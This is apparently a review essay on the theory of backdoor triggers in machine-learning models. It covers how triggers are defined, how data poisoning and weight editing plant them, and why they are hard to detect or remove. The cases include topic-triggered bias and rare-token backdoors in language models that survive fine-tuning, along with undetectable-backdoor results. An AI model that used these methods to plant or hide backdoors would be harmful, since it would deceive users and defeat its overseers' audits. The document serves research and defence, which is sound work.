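# Formal Models of Backdoor Triggers: Learnability, Detectability, and What They Predict for Semantic and Sparse Triggers

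## What a backdoor trigger is and what a theory of triggers should predict

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted. The model works normally on nearly all inputs but switches to the attacker's behaviour when an input meets a secret condition. The trigger is the feature of the input, or the change to it, that meets the condition. The term "backdoor" comes from ordinary software, where it means malicious code that, for example, lets in anyone who types a particular password. A neural network's backdoor is stored in the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as everything else the network has learned, so there is no separate line of code to look for.

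Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs of animals and vehicles, but an attacker has pasted a small red square into 1% of the training images and relabelled them "dog". The trained model still classifies a photograph of a horse correctly, but labels it "dog" if the red square is added. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to illustrate the problem. It also reports a version of the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, in which a random 1% of the training images were given a red square and relabelled to one fixed class.

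### Two functions and three measurements

Researchers use the word "trigger" for two mathematical objects. One is an edit, a function π that takes an input x and returns a changed input π(x). Here, π pastes the square. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch et al., 2026) defines a trigger for a model f and a target label y as an edit that keeps the input within a small distance of the original, d(π(x), x) ≤ ε₁, and after which f outputs y with high probability, P(f(π(x)) = y) ≥ 1 − ε₂.

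The other object is the trigger condition, a yes/no test on inputs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) writes it as a function that returns 1 if an input carries the backdoor trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the model to behave differently from an honestly trained one wherever the function returns 1. Any edit defines a condition, which an input meets if the edit could have produced it. Khaddaj and colleagues get from an edit to a condition in this way.

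Defining a trigger as a condition on the input is more general than defining it as a small edit. If the trigger is a topic, such as a certain politician, a user meets the condition by asking about it, and nobody needs to edit the input. Requiring a small distance between the original and edited inputs also suits some triggers badly. Abad and colleagues concede that when a whole image is distorted, it is not always possible to say under which distance the change is small, and the difficulty is surely worse for a sentence rewritten in biblical English. A theory stated only in terms of small edits therefore excludes many semantic triggers, which are ordinary meanings or natural features such as a topic, a style or a hat.

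Researchers report three numbers from backdoor experiments. The poisoning fraction is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, 1% in the red-square case. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A careful attacker keeps it close to that of a model without a backdoor, because a user who tests the model will check it. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, compute it only on test items whose true label differs from the target. Otherwise, if the target were "dog", a dog image with a red square would count as a success even if the model had simply classified it correctly.

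A high success rate does not show that the model has learned the condition the attacker intended. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) therefore also measured how often the wrong key, such as a different pair of glasses, set off the backdoor, which should never happen in a good attack.

The red square is an example of dirty-label poisoning. The attacker changes the labels, so someone looking through the data may notice a horse labelled "dog". Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct, so nothing in the training set is false. Khaddaj and colleagues used a hat, a feature like any other, as the trigger. They pasted rendered hats onto photographs of cats from ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to another photograph then pulled the model's prediction towards "cat".

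### Three ways in

Attackers most often plant backdoors by poisoning training data. This method also puts them in the weakest position, because they supply only some of the examples and can't control how the victim's algorithm learns from them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attackers knew neither the model nor the other training data.

An attacker who runs the training can do more than add poisoned examples. Gu and colleagues considered a user who sends a network design to an outside company and gets trained weights back. Such a company can also change settings like the learning rate, which Gu and colleagues had to do in some runs to get training to converge. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) added a second objective that trained the model to distinguish poisoned texts from clean ones, because they expected an abstract trigger such as writing style to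 be harder to learn than an inserted word.

The third route is to edit the weights directly. A comparison attack in *TrojText* (2023) changes 500 selected weights in the last layer of an already trained language model. Gu and colleagues combined training with editing. They found groups of neurons in a traffic-sign classifier that fired only when the trigger was present, and multiplied those neurons' input weights by a constant. A factor of 20 lowered the network's accuracy after a user retrained it on Swedish signs, from 61.6% to 45.1% on triggered images and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean images.

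How an attacker plants a backdoor determines what limits the attacker. If the attacker poisons the training data, the network has to learn the trigger from a few examples among many clean ones. An attacker who controls the weights needs only a trigger that the network can compute, and the backdoors that cryptographers have designed depend on this control.

### The triggers, in order of appearance

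In BadNets, published in August 2017, Gu and colleagues used a patch as the trigger. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner was enough to activate the backdoor. In the attacks that made the model classify one chosen digit as another, it failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On American traffic signs, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note made the model classify over 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

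In December of that year, Chen and colleagues attacked face recognition by blending a faint cartoon of Hello Kitty over the whole photograph. Each pixel becomes α times the cartoon's pixel plus (1 − α) times the original. They also used glasses as a trigger, which an attacker can wear.

Text triggers came later, and *Hidden Killer* dates the first study devoted to them to 2019. That study's trigger was a fixed sentence about having watched a 3D movie, inserted into film reviews. Rare-word triggers followed in 2020. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, from that year, the attacker publishes a general-purpose language model with a backdoor triggered by a meaningless token such as "cf". The backdoor survives when a user fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own task).

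Inserted words look odd, and defenders soon learned to filter them out. In May 2021, Qi and colleagues used sentence structure as the trigger instead, rewriting text to fit a grammatical template that opens with a subordinate clause, as in "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Against one defence, this trigger kept a success rate above 90%, while inserted triggers dropped to about 50%. An October 2021 attack used style as the trigger, paraphrasing texts into the manner of the Bible, Shakespeare or tweets, and had success rates above 90% in almost all cases.

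*WaNet* (2021) moved image triggers in the same direction by introducing warping, a slight, smooth distortion of the whole picture that people hardly notice. The paper also reports that the first networks trained this way had high attack success but had learned pixel-level traces left by the warping rather than the warping itself. The success rate did not reveal that the learned trigger differed from the intended one.

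The newest type of trigger is a topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) studies models that, for instance, are always negative about one political figure but otherwise answer normally. In over a thousand evaluations, topic triggers were generally better than token triggers at producing negative bias, and neither kind produced positive bias reliably. The paper calls token triggers "syntactic", whereas *Hidden Killer* uses that word to refer to grammar.

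The triggers introduced from 2017 to 2021 are still the standard test cases. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) includes attacks triggered by sentence structure and by style. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses rare tokens, a fixed phrase and the same subordinate-clause template as *Hidden Killer*.

### Sparse is not the same as rare

A sparse trigger changes only a few coordinates of the input, such as a few pixels or tokens. A rare trigger is one whose condition ordinary inputs almost never meet, regardless of how much of the input it involves. The two properties vary independently, but people confuse them because the famous early examples had both. Gu and colleagues used a bright pixel in the corner of a digit image, which changed only 1 of 784 coordinates. It never occurred by accident, because they had checked that the corner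 was dark in every clean image.

| | Ordinary inputs almost never meet the condition | Ordinary inputs often meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger touches a few coordinates | A bright corner pixel on a digit; the token "cf" | The word "film" in film reviews |
| The trigger touches much or all of the input | A faint cartoon over the whole photograph; an unusual sentence template | A formal style in a collection of news reports |

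Rarity depends on the data set. The template in *Hidden Killer* is good English and one of the twenty most common templates in the data behind the paraphrasing tool. Qi and colleagues chose it because it was the least frequent of those twenty in the texts they were attacking.

Attackers prefer rare triggers because common ones reduce clean accuracy and make training harder. If a share q of clean inputs meets the trigger condition and the backdoor fires on all of them, clean accuracy falls by up to q. Training is harder because the trigger no longer consistently predicts the attacker's label. If red squares already appeared on 1% of the honest photographs, none of them showing dogs, then only half of the photographs with red squares in the poisoned set would be labeled "dog".

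A distinctive trigger also risks being conspicuous. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) notes that a very distinctive style, like the Bible's, may work better as a trigger but is easier to spot as an outlier, so the attacker looks for something in between. This is sound practical advice, but it doesn't specify where the optimum lies, which a theory should predict.

### Can a model learn the trigger, and from how many examples?

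A theory of triggers should predict whether a given model can learn a given trigger while keeping its clean accuracy, how many poisoned examples that takes, and whether a given defender can detect, reconstruct or remove the resulting backdoor.

The measured answers to the second question vary widely. Chen and colleagues worked with about 600,000 training images of 1,283 people. Five poisoned images sufficed when the trigger was one particular photograph with slight noise, and 57 sufficed for a pair of purple sunglasses (success above 90%). The blended patterns took 115 for success above 80%. *Hidden Killer* used poisoning fractions of 20% to 30%. Its fractions are not minimum requirements, but the gap is still huge. Qi and colleagues chose the fraction with the highest success rate among those that lowered clean accuracy by less than two points.

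Part of it may come from the choice of unit. Fifty-seven images are about 0.01% of that training set, but would be roughly a tenth of the target person's pictures if that person had an average number of them. The kind of trigger matters too. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) systematically compared image triggers across more than 11,000 backdoored models and found that trigger size influenced success more than the poisoning fraction did.

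The VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is a standard tool in learning theory for studying how many examples a learner needs. It is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For example, the class of conditions "pixel i is bright" on the 784-pixel digit images contains 784 functions. Labelling k images in every possible way requires 2ᵏ different functions, so the VC dimension of this class is at most 9. If the class instead contains every possible yes/no function of an image, its VC dimension is the number of possible images.

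The number of examples needed to learn a class of triggers grows roughly in proportion to its VC dimension. A learner restricted to single-pixel triggers would therefore need very few examples. A neural network has no such restriction, and its own VC dimension is enormous, so the bound for the trigger class alone does not determine how many poisoned images a real attack needs.

### Detecting, reconstructing and removing

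Detection means deciding whether a training set, a trained model or a single incoming input contains a backdoor or its trigger, and a method that works for one of these may not work for another. Reconstruction, often called trigger inversion, means searching for inputs that activate the hidden behaviour until one finds the trigger or something that acts like it. The aim of removal is a model that no longer shows the behaviour but still performs its intended task well.

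Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. An auditor who catches a contractor tampering with training files knows that something is wrong but may not know what triggers it. Removal is possible without detection. In the study by Das and colleagues, the defenders know nothing about the trigger and treat the model as a precaution. The two treatments tested there suppressed the backdoors, but they either substantially reduced general ability or required heavy computation.

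More surprisingly, reconstructing a trigger and disabling it can leave the backdoor in place. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues applied defences that reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. They then found other changes to the image that produced the same target label over 90% of the time.

It is debatable how much of this effect comes from the original backdoor. Ordinary neural networks can also be fooled by small, carefully computed changes to the input, known as adversarial examples, and a standard method for finding these worked about as well here as the authors' own. The authors reply that the changes push the network's internal state in the same direction as the original trigger did. That is reasonable evidence, but their formal definition of an alternative trigger requires only that the network output the target label, so an adversarial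 example would also qualify. Either way, a defender who has found and neutralised one working trigger cannot conclude that the model is clean.

What a defender can achieve also depends on access. A white-box defender can see the model's weights, while a black-box defender sees only its answers to queries. (Papers on attacks also use "black-box" for an attacker who can only poison the data.) The difference between sparse and rare triggers matters in black-box testing. A tester who draws ordinary inputs at random needs about 1/q queries on average before one of them meets the trigger condition. No clean digit contains the bright corner pixel, so this tester would never meet that trigger. But a tester who suspects a single pixel can light each of the 784 pixels in turn on a handful of images, which takes a few thousand queries. A cartoon blended over the whole picture is equally rare, but the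 tester has no such list of candidates to try.

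## Why formal models of triggers are scarce

To list candidate triggers, a tester must know what distinguishes a trigger from everything else an input may contain. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nothing does unless one makes assumptions about the data. This is the main reason theorems about triggers are scarce, though more mundane obstacles also contribute.

### Hats and tennis balls

Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers. This idea comes from robust statistics, where an adversary chooses a fraction ε of the data and the rest comes from a known distribution. The goal is to find the adversary's points, or to learn well despite them. Proofs in that field depend heavily on assumptions about the distribution of the clean data, for example that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve.

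Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto ImageNet cats as a backdoor trigger. The trigger works, but the hats are hard to call outliers. Hats already occur in ImageNet, though rarely, and the altered photographs look at least somewhat realistic and have true labels. It isn't obvious that a detector should flag a photograph of a cat wearing a hat, and an attacker with better photo-editing tools or an image generator could probably make the pictures look unedited.

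The other demonstration uses unaltered training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and an ordinary model trained on it will label a picture of something else "tennis ball" if someone adds a ball to the picture. The edit is small and produces a label the attacker chose, so by most definitions the ball is a backdoor trigger. A 2019 study found a similar case in CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to images of other classes makes models more likely to predict "deer".

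The formal definitions don't distinguish these cases. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function from inputs to 0 or 1, and a trigger condition is also such a function. "Contains cat ears" and "contains a red square" therefore both count as features. They differ in how they got into the data, which neither the data nor the trained model records.

### What the argument rules out

Imagine two identical collections of photographs. In one, some owners happened to put hats on their cats, while in the other an attacker pasted the hats in. A detector that receives only the photographs must return the same verdict for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Bayes' rule shows where an assumption would have to enter. For a training set S,

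odds(attack given S) = prior odds(attack) × P(S given attack) / P(S given no attack).

The denominator is the probability that honest data collection would produce this data. Estimating it even roughly requires some idea of how often cats wear hats in honestly collected photographs. If we know they almost never do, a few hundred cats in hats look very suspicious.

So the argument rules out only detection without assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, since they build a detection algorithm on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) later proved a similar theorem, that no detector works against every attacker without some knowledge of the attacker, except when the data can take only a very small number of distinct values. They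 add that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios, as some published methods do.

Some of the necessary assumptions are weak enough that few people would dispute them. For example, a person who relabels a sample of the data can catch dirty-label poisoning by assuming only that honest labels are mostly right. The argument is therefore strongest for clean-label poisoning, especially with semantic triggers.

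A trusted set of clean examples also helps. *The Last Line of Defense*, a 2025 survey of defence evaluation by Abad and colleagues, describes access to such a set as a standard assumption. Suppose that 1% of the cats in the suspect data wear hats and that a trusted sample of 1,000 cats includes none wearing a hat. If 1% were the natural rate, the chance of seeing no hats would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 23,000. That is strong evidence of tampering, but only for a defender who thought to count hats. A defender who instead checks 23,000 features of the same rarity should expect about one such coincidence in untampered data.

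The owner of a model might well want to know about the tennis ball, because an attacker can exploit it as easily as a planted trigger. Finding every small edit that controls the output is a well-defined task, since it doesn't matter how the model came to respond to each edit. However, ordinary models also respond to such edits, so finding them doesn't identify the models that someone has attacked.

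### Stand-ins for real data

A proof has to start from an assumption about honest data, but Khaddaj and colleagues write that "we lack almost any formal characterization of how image datasets are distributed". Theorists therefore assume simpler distributions. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that, beyond some distance from the class average, examples of a class get steadily rarer in every direction, as they do in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) assumes two classes, both Gaussian clouds with the same spread.

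These stand-ins can work surprisingly well. Flynn and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and, for comparison, on random points from a matching pair of Gaussian distributions. As they varied the strength of the trigger, the results on the photographs closely followed those on the random points, and the theory predicted both.

This is probably because a linear classifier working on pixels responds mainly to averages and correlations, which the Gaussian clouds reproduce. A hat is harder to describe in these terms because hats vary in colour, position and size, so no single direction in pixel space corresponds to adding a hat. Text is harder still, because one cannot add a vector to a sentence. Wang and colleagues allow the input to be an embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent a sentence internally, and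 one can add a vector to that. But the assumption is then about how embeddings are distributed, and an attacker who rewrites sentences in another style has no reason to move every embedding by the same amount.

### Too many possible triggers

The number of possible trigger conditions is enormous even for tiny inputs. Ten black-or-white pixels allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 images, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ yes/no functions of an image, each a possible trigger condition. If the input is text with no length limit, the number of possible conditions is infinite.

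A single condition can also cover an unlimited number of inputs. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can block a one-token trigger by blocking the token. If the condition is a writing style, the attacker can replace each blocked text with a new one in the same style. The defender then has to recover the condition itself, so a theory that describes only individual triggers is of little use.

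A theorist can restrict triggers to one family, such as fixed changes to the pixels, and prove fairly precise theorems, but these don't apply to an attacker who uses another kind of trigger. The alternative is to reason about whole classes of functions. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2025, asking which classes a defender can protect if the attacker chooses the function directly.

General results of this kind tend to be loose. One of Kaneko's theorems bounds the number of labelled examples a defender needs by roughly d/ε, where d is the VC dimension of the functions the defender considers and ε is the error the defender will tolerate. Kaneko concedes that d makes the bound loose at the scale of current language models. The models in the accompanying experiments have 7 to 9 billion parameters. If d is at least that large, the bound is billions of examples, more triggered inputs than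 any defender will collect.

### From simple models to deep networks

Theorists usually simplify the model as well as the data. In 2021, Manoj and Blum proposed a measure of how much backdoor data a class of models can memorize and applied it to linear models. Flynn and colleagues also prove their theorems for linear classifiers, where training has a single best solution that they can describe with equations. Deep networks have many good solutions, and which one training reaches depends partly on the random starting weights.

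Goldwasser and colleagues' work of 2022 shows how much can depend on these restrictions. They proved that an attacker who controls training can hide a backdoor even from a defender who sees all the weights. According to *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), they were also the first to define an undetectable backdoor formally, five years after BadNets. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why the proof for a white-box defender does not extend to the networks that people download and use:

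- The proof is about networks with one layer whose honest weights come from a known random distribution. "No backdoor" then has an exact statistical meaning, and the proof shows that no efficient test can tell the altered weights from honest ones. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in a trained network.
- In a network with many layers, a change to one layer alters what every later layer receives. A proof about a single layer never has to deal with this.

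*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers deep networks, but only those whose first layer is a matrix of random Gaussian weights that compresses the input.

Many theorems also assume that a trigger is a fixed shift, which real triggers often aren't. Wang and colleagues model a trigger as one vector η that the attacker adds to every input. *RPP* (2026) likewise assumes an added trigger δ when it guarantees the detection of certain poisoned samples. A bright pixel in the dark corner of a digit fits this model exactly, because the change is the same in every image. The two oldest kinds of image attack, pasting and blending, generally fit it only approximately. Pasting a square onto a photograph causes a change that depends on the pixels underneath. In the blended attack, the change to an image x is α(k − x), where k is the cartoon, so it also differs from image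 to image. With WaNet's warping, the change depends on the whole picture.

The theorems may still hold for deep networks. Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned, and found the same patterns that they had proved for linear models. That is encouraging, but they tested only one network and one pair of classes, so someone with a different network would have to run the experiment again.

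### Attackers read the papers

Attackers can try to defeat a defence by violating the assumption it relies on. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions and find a weakness in each group.

Some defences assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in the model's internal representations. In 2022, researchers published attacks designed to prevent this separation. Other defences assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, and they fail against the pasted hat. A third group assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. Suitable clean-label attacks violate this assumption, since correctly labelled poisoned examples can still improve that accuracy.

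The last group assumes that the clean data lets a model classify well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. Levine and Feizi's 2021 defence uses this assumption to certify that no attack below a certain size can succeed. But many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few examples, so the certificate covers only a small number of poisoned examples if the model is to remain competitive.

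A proof that a defence catches every trigger with a certain property loses most of its practical value once attackers choose triggers without that property. Cryptographers avoid this problem by proving results about every attacker with limited computing power, which is much harder. Khaddaj and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature. If an attacker violates this assumption, some feature already in the data would make a better trigger, so the attacker has gained little by planting one.

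### What gets published

Researchers can also publish without any theory. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. The most common test cases were BadNets and the blended attack, both from 2017. By the survey's dating, the five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Only 9 of the 183 papers reported how stealthy the attacks were.

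The survey is inconsistent about adaptive attackers, who know the defence and try to get around it. According to its introduction, researchers almost never test against them, but by its own count about 58% of the defences consider one. The count is the better guide, although a defence that considers an adaptive attacker may still fail against a good one.

Defences that did well on the usual tests often failed on harder ones. When Abad and colleagues ran a selection of the defences themselves, only Metasift worked on ImageNet-1K, keeping the attack success rate at or below about 1% with clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. The others either failed to stop the attacks or ruined the model. More sophisticated defences also sometimes failed against simple attacks, and one based on clustering left BadNets with a success rate of 93.8%.

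These habits plausibly hold theory back, though this is an inference. If researchers can publish a defence by lowering the success rate of a few well-known attacks, they don't have to say which triggers it covers. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in attack research. It calls most attacks "engineering-driven" and describes researchers trying one trigger after another until something works, then reporting the result. The paper introduces a theory-based attack of its own, which gave Feng, Pu and colleagues a reason to criticise the alternative, but the survey's figures for defences fit their description. Theoretical work can also be disconnected from practical attacks. One of the 183 papers proposed a theoretical framework against data poisoning but did not test it against any specific attack.

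### Is theory still scarce?

Less than it was. The table lists twelve formal works and the main question that each addresses.

| Year | Work | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Manoj and Blum | How much backdoor data can a class of models memorize? |
| 2022 | Goldwasser and colleagues | Can whoever trains a model hide a backdoor from every efficient test? |
| 2023 | Khaddaj and colleagues | Under what assumption can a defender find the poisoned training examples? |
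| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | How do the poisoning fraction and the trigger's size and direction affect success? |
| 2024 | Pichler and colleagues | Can a detector work without knowledge of the attacker? |
| 2025 | Christiano and colleagues | For which classes of functions can a defender recognise the trigger when it arrives? |
| 2025 | Feng and colleagues | Why can a few relabelled examples near a class boundary be enough? |
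| 2026 | *RPP* | When is a defence certain to detect a sample with an additive trigger? |
| 2026 | Flynn and colleagues | Does a stronger trigger in training always make a stronger attack? |
| 2026 | *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Can an attacker hide a backdoor in the weights of a pre-trained network with many layers? |
| 2026 | *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | Can a backdoor leave no statistical trace in a network with a random first layer? |
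| 2026 | Kaneko | Can poisoning install a condition that a defender is unable to reconstruct? |

Five of the twelve papers date from 2026, and the list is incomplete. Flynn and colleagues cite three more theoretical papers, which they also date to 2026. Formal papers are still few compared with the 183 on defences alone, but it is no longer true that formal work barely exists.

Flynn and colleagues nevertheless wrote in May 2026 that current work was "largely empirical or reliant on lower dimensional bounds". Such bounds hold when training examples far outnumber input coordinates. Their own CIFAR-10 experiment had only about three examples per coordinate, and the older analysis misses effects that appear at that ratio. Their verdict seems fair for statistical work on how poisoning changes a model. It is too harsh for the whole field, because their review of earlier theory leaves out the cryptographic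 results that began with Goldwasser and colleagues.

Theory that gives numbers for a particular trigger in a particular deep network is still scarce. Flynn and colleagues leave deep networks, more than two classes and less uniform ways of poisoning to future work, and they propose no defence. Wang and colleagues keep the poisoning fraction fixed as the training set grows, and leave open when an attack can succeed if that fraction shrinks towards zero. They suspect that the answer depends on both the data and the learning algorithm. This gap is important because the sunglasses attack on face recognition needed to poison only about 0.01% of the training set.

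*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* reports experiments in which backdoors much stronger than its theorem covers also seemed hard to break. The paper's explanation, which nobody has proved yet, is that these backdoors leave statistical traces, but any test able to find them may take too long to run.

A defender who wants to reconstruct a trigger condition must first obtain representative examples of triggered inputs and then learn the condition from them. Kaneko's theorems cover the learning and assume the defender already has the examples. Kaneko identifies this as a gap, and it matters especially for rare triggers. In practice, defenders get examples by deliberately trying to provoke the model or by investigating after an attack, and an attacker can make such examples very hard to find.

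## How much hidden behaviour a model can learn, and from how few poisoned examples

Like a defender, a poisoned model needs examples to learn a trigger condition. Its only examples are the ones the attacker slipped into the training data, and it must fit them without getting worse at its ordinary task. Whether it can do this depends on how much its behaviour can vary while still fitting the ordinary data. Manoj and Blum proved a formal version of this idea in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021).

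### Room for a second function

Manoj and Blum consider a learner that sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. The labels come from a true classifier h*, which belongs to H, the set of functions the learner can choose from. The learner picks any function in H that makes the fewest errors on the training data, a rule known as empirical risk minimization.

The attacker knows h* and the distribution of the data, which is generous. They choose a target label t and an edit that leaves the true label of ordinary inputs unchanged. They then draw m inputs from the other class, edit them, label them t and add them to the clean training set, so this is dirty-label poisoning. The attack succeeds if two things hold:

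- Some function in H fits all the clean and poisoned examples without error.
- However many clean examples there are, the learner ends up, with probability at least 1 − δ, with a function that gives the label t to at least a share 1 − ε of edited inputs from the other class.

If the clean set is large enough, the learned function will also be accurate on clean inputs.

Memorization capacity measures how much room there is for such a function. It is the largest number k of disjoint, non-empty sets of inputs that functions in H can label in all 2ᵏ ways, with one label per set, while still agreeing with h* on ordinary inputs with probability 1. The VC dimension also requires every labelling to be possible, but it doesn't require agreement with h*, so the capacity is never larger than the VC dimension.

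For a backdoor, each set must consist of the edited versions of all ordinary inputs outside the target class. Manoj and Blum prove that an attack can succeed if the capacity for these sets is at least 1, and that no attack can succeed if it is 0. With a capacity of k, the attacker can install k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and label.

These theorems cover only perfect backdoors, where the function agrees with h* with probability 1. This excludes triggers that sometimes appear in ordinary inputs, such as a hat on a cat. A real attacker would readily give up 0.1% of clean accuracy, so zero capacity rules out a perfect backdoor but may still allow a useful one.

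### Where the spare capacity lies

Suppose each input is a list of five numbers, and the last three are zero in every ordinary input. The first number is between 1 and 5 or between −5 and −1, and its sign is the true label. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum.

The weights (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) classify every ordinary input correctly. So do the weights (1, 0, 10, 0, 0), because the 10 always multiplies a zero. With the second set of weights, the ordinary input (−3, 2, 0, 0, 0) scores −3 and gets the label −1. If a trigger sets the third number to 1, the input becomes (−3, 2, 1, 0, 0), which scores −3 + 10 = 7 and gets the label +1. With the same trigger, even an input that starts with −5 scores +5. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025), a doctoral thesis that restates the framework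 with full proofs, uses the general form of this construction, giving an unused direction enough weight to override the largest score in the clean training set.

The inputs here have d = 5 dimensions, but ordinary inputs span only s = 2 of them. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity in such cases is at least d − s, which is 3 here. For example, the weights (1, 0, 10, −10, 10) contain three backdoors, two that force the label +1 and one that forces −1. The attacker could have chosen any of the eight combinations of forced labels.

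A linear classifier's spare capacity lies in the directions along which ordinary data never vary. The always-dark corner pixel in BadNets was one such direction. If 100 of the 784 pixels were dark in every clean image, a linear classifier would have room for at least 100 backdoors.

The attacker doesn't need to know which directions the data leave unused. On average, only a fraction s/d of a random direction's squared length lies in the space that the data fill, which is 1% if s = 20 and d = 2,000. Manoj shows that a random trigger works with high probability once d exceeds a constant times (s + log(1/δ))/γ², where γ is the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest ordinary input. The 2021 paper needed a slightly larger d. In this model any unused direction works as a trigger, though some work better than others.

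The capacity drops to zero if the data vary in every direction. Suppose every possible input is a point in a disc, ordinary inputs fall everywhere in it, and the classifiers are straight lines through the centre. Tilting the true line by one degree mislabels two thin wedges, which contain about 0.6% of the inputs if they are evenly spread. No other line agrees with the true one on all ordinary inputs, so any backdoor would mislabel some of them. An attacker who tolerates these errors gains little, because the tilt changes only the labels of inputs already close to the line. Manoj and Blum prove the zero-capacity result for convex bodies in any number of dimensions.

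A learner can still be vulnerable when the data fill the input space. Let the inputs be numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let H contain every function that switches its label at most 10 times. If the true function switches 4 times, 6 switches are spare. Flipping the label at a single point and back uses two of them, so the capacity is at least (10 − 4)/2 = 3. An ordinary input lands on any of these points with probability zero. Spare complexity can therefore leave room for a backdoor, just as spare dimensions can. Deep networks usually have plenty of both, so their capacity is presumably well above zero, and the yes-or-no part of the theorem is of little use to their owners.

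### Deleting the poison or learning despite it

Manoj and Blum also examine what a defender must do. They count a classifier as wrong on an example if any edit in a given family makes it output the wrong label. Adversarial training means training to minimize this stricter error.

They then compare two tasks. In filtering, the defender keeps nearly all the clean examples and deletes enough poisoned ones that adversarial training on the rest gives a robust classifier. In robust learning, the defender must produce such a classifier from the contaminated data by any method. Manoj and Blum prove that an algorithm for either task yields an algorithm for the other. Roughly, filtering leads to robust learning because adversarial training works once most of the poison is gone. In the other direction, a robust classifier gives edited inputs their true labels, so the defender can delete the examples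 whose given labels differ from the classifier's predictions.

The equivalence rests on several assumptions:

- The defender knows the family of edits, and all of them preserve the true label.
- The stricter error has a finite VC dimension, and there are enough clean examples relative to it.
- At most a third of the training set is poisoned when going from filtering to robust learning, and at most a sixth in the other direction.
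- For the two tasks to be equally hard to compute, the defender also needs an efficient way to carry out adversarial training.

Knowing the edits is the most demanding of these requirements. It is plausible when the trigger is a small change to pixels, but much less so when it is a hat. Manoj and Blum also concede that arguments of this type do not explain why neural networks generalize, so their results do not automatically apply to deep learning.

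A related theorem shows how training can reveal an attack. In the five-number example, the margin is 1 and the trigger moves an input by 1. Weights of length 1 are enough for the clean data, but the backdoored weights (1, 0, 10, 0, 0) have length about 10. A learner that caps the length at 1 can't fit the poisoned examples, and that failure reveals the attack. The same holds for any trigger that moves an input by no more than the margin γ. The original input has to score at most −1 and its edited copy at least +1. Raising the score by 2 over a distance of at most γ requires weights of length at least 2/γ, twice the length needed for the clean data. In a small test on MNIST, the error that remained after adversarial training also rose with the poisoning fraction.

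### A race between the trigger and the features

Manoj and Blum's theorem applies to any learner that fits its training data, so it doesn't account for how networks train. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) analyses training step by step in a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same weights to each part of an image.

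In their model, an image consists of separate tiles. One tile holds one of K useful features, each a vector of length 1 whose sign gives the class. Another tile holds strong noise, and the rest hold faint noise. The attacker overwrites a faint tile with a trigger vector v, which is at right angles to every feature, and changes the label. Li and Liu prove that the network reaches both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate if

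(number of poisoned images) × ‖v‖² is much larger than n/K,

where ‖v‖ is the length of the trigger vector and n is the size of the training set.

The right-hand side is the number of images that contain a given feature. In Li and Liu's account, each training image pulls the weights towards the vectors it contains, so the model learns a vector faster if it is longer or appears in more images. With 10,000 images and 100 features, each feature appears in about 100 images. A trigger as long as a feature then needs well over 100 poisoned images, while one three times as long needs well over 11. The poisoned images must also remain a small share of the training set, because their false labels slow the learning of real features.

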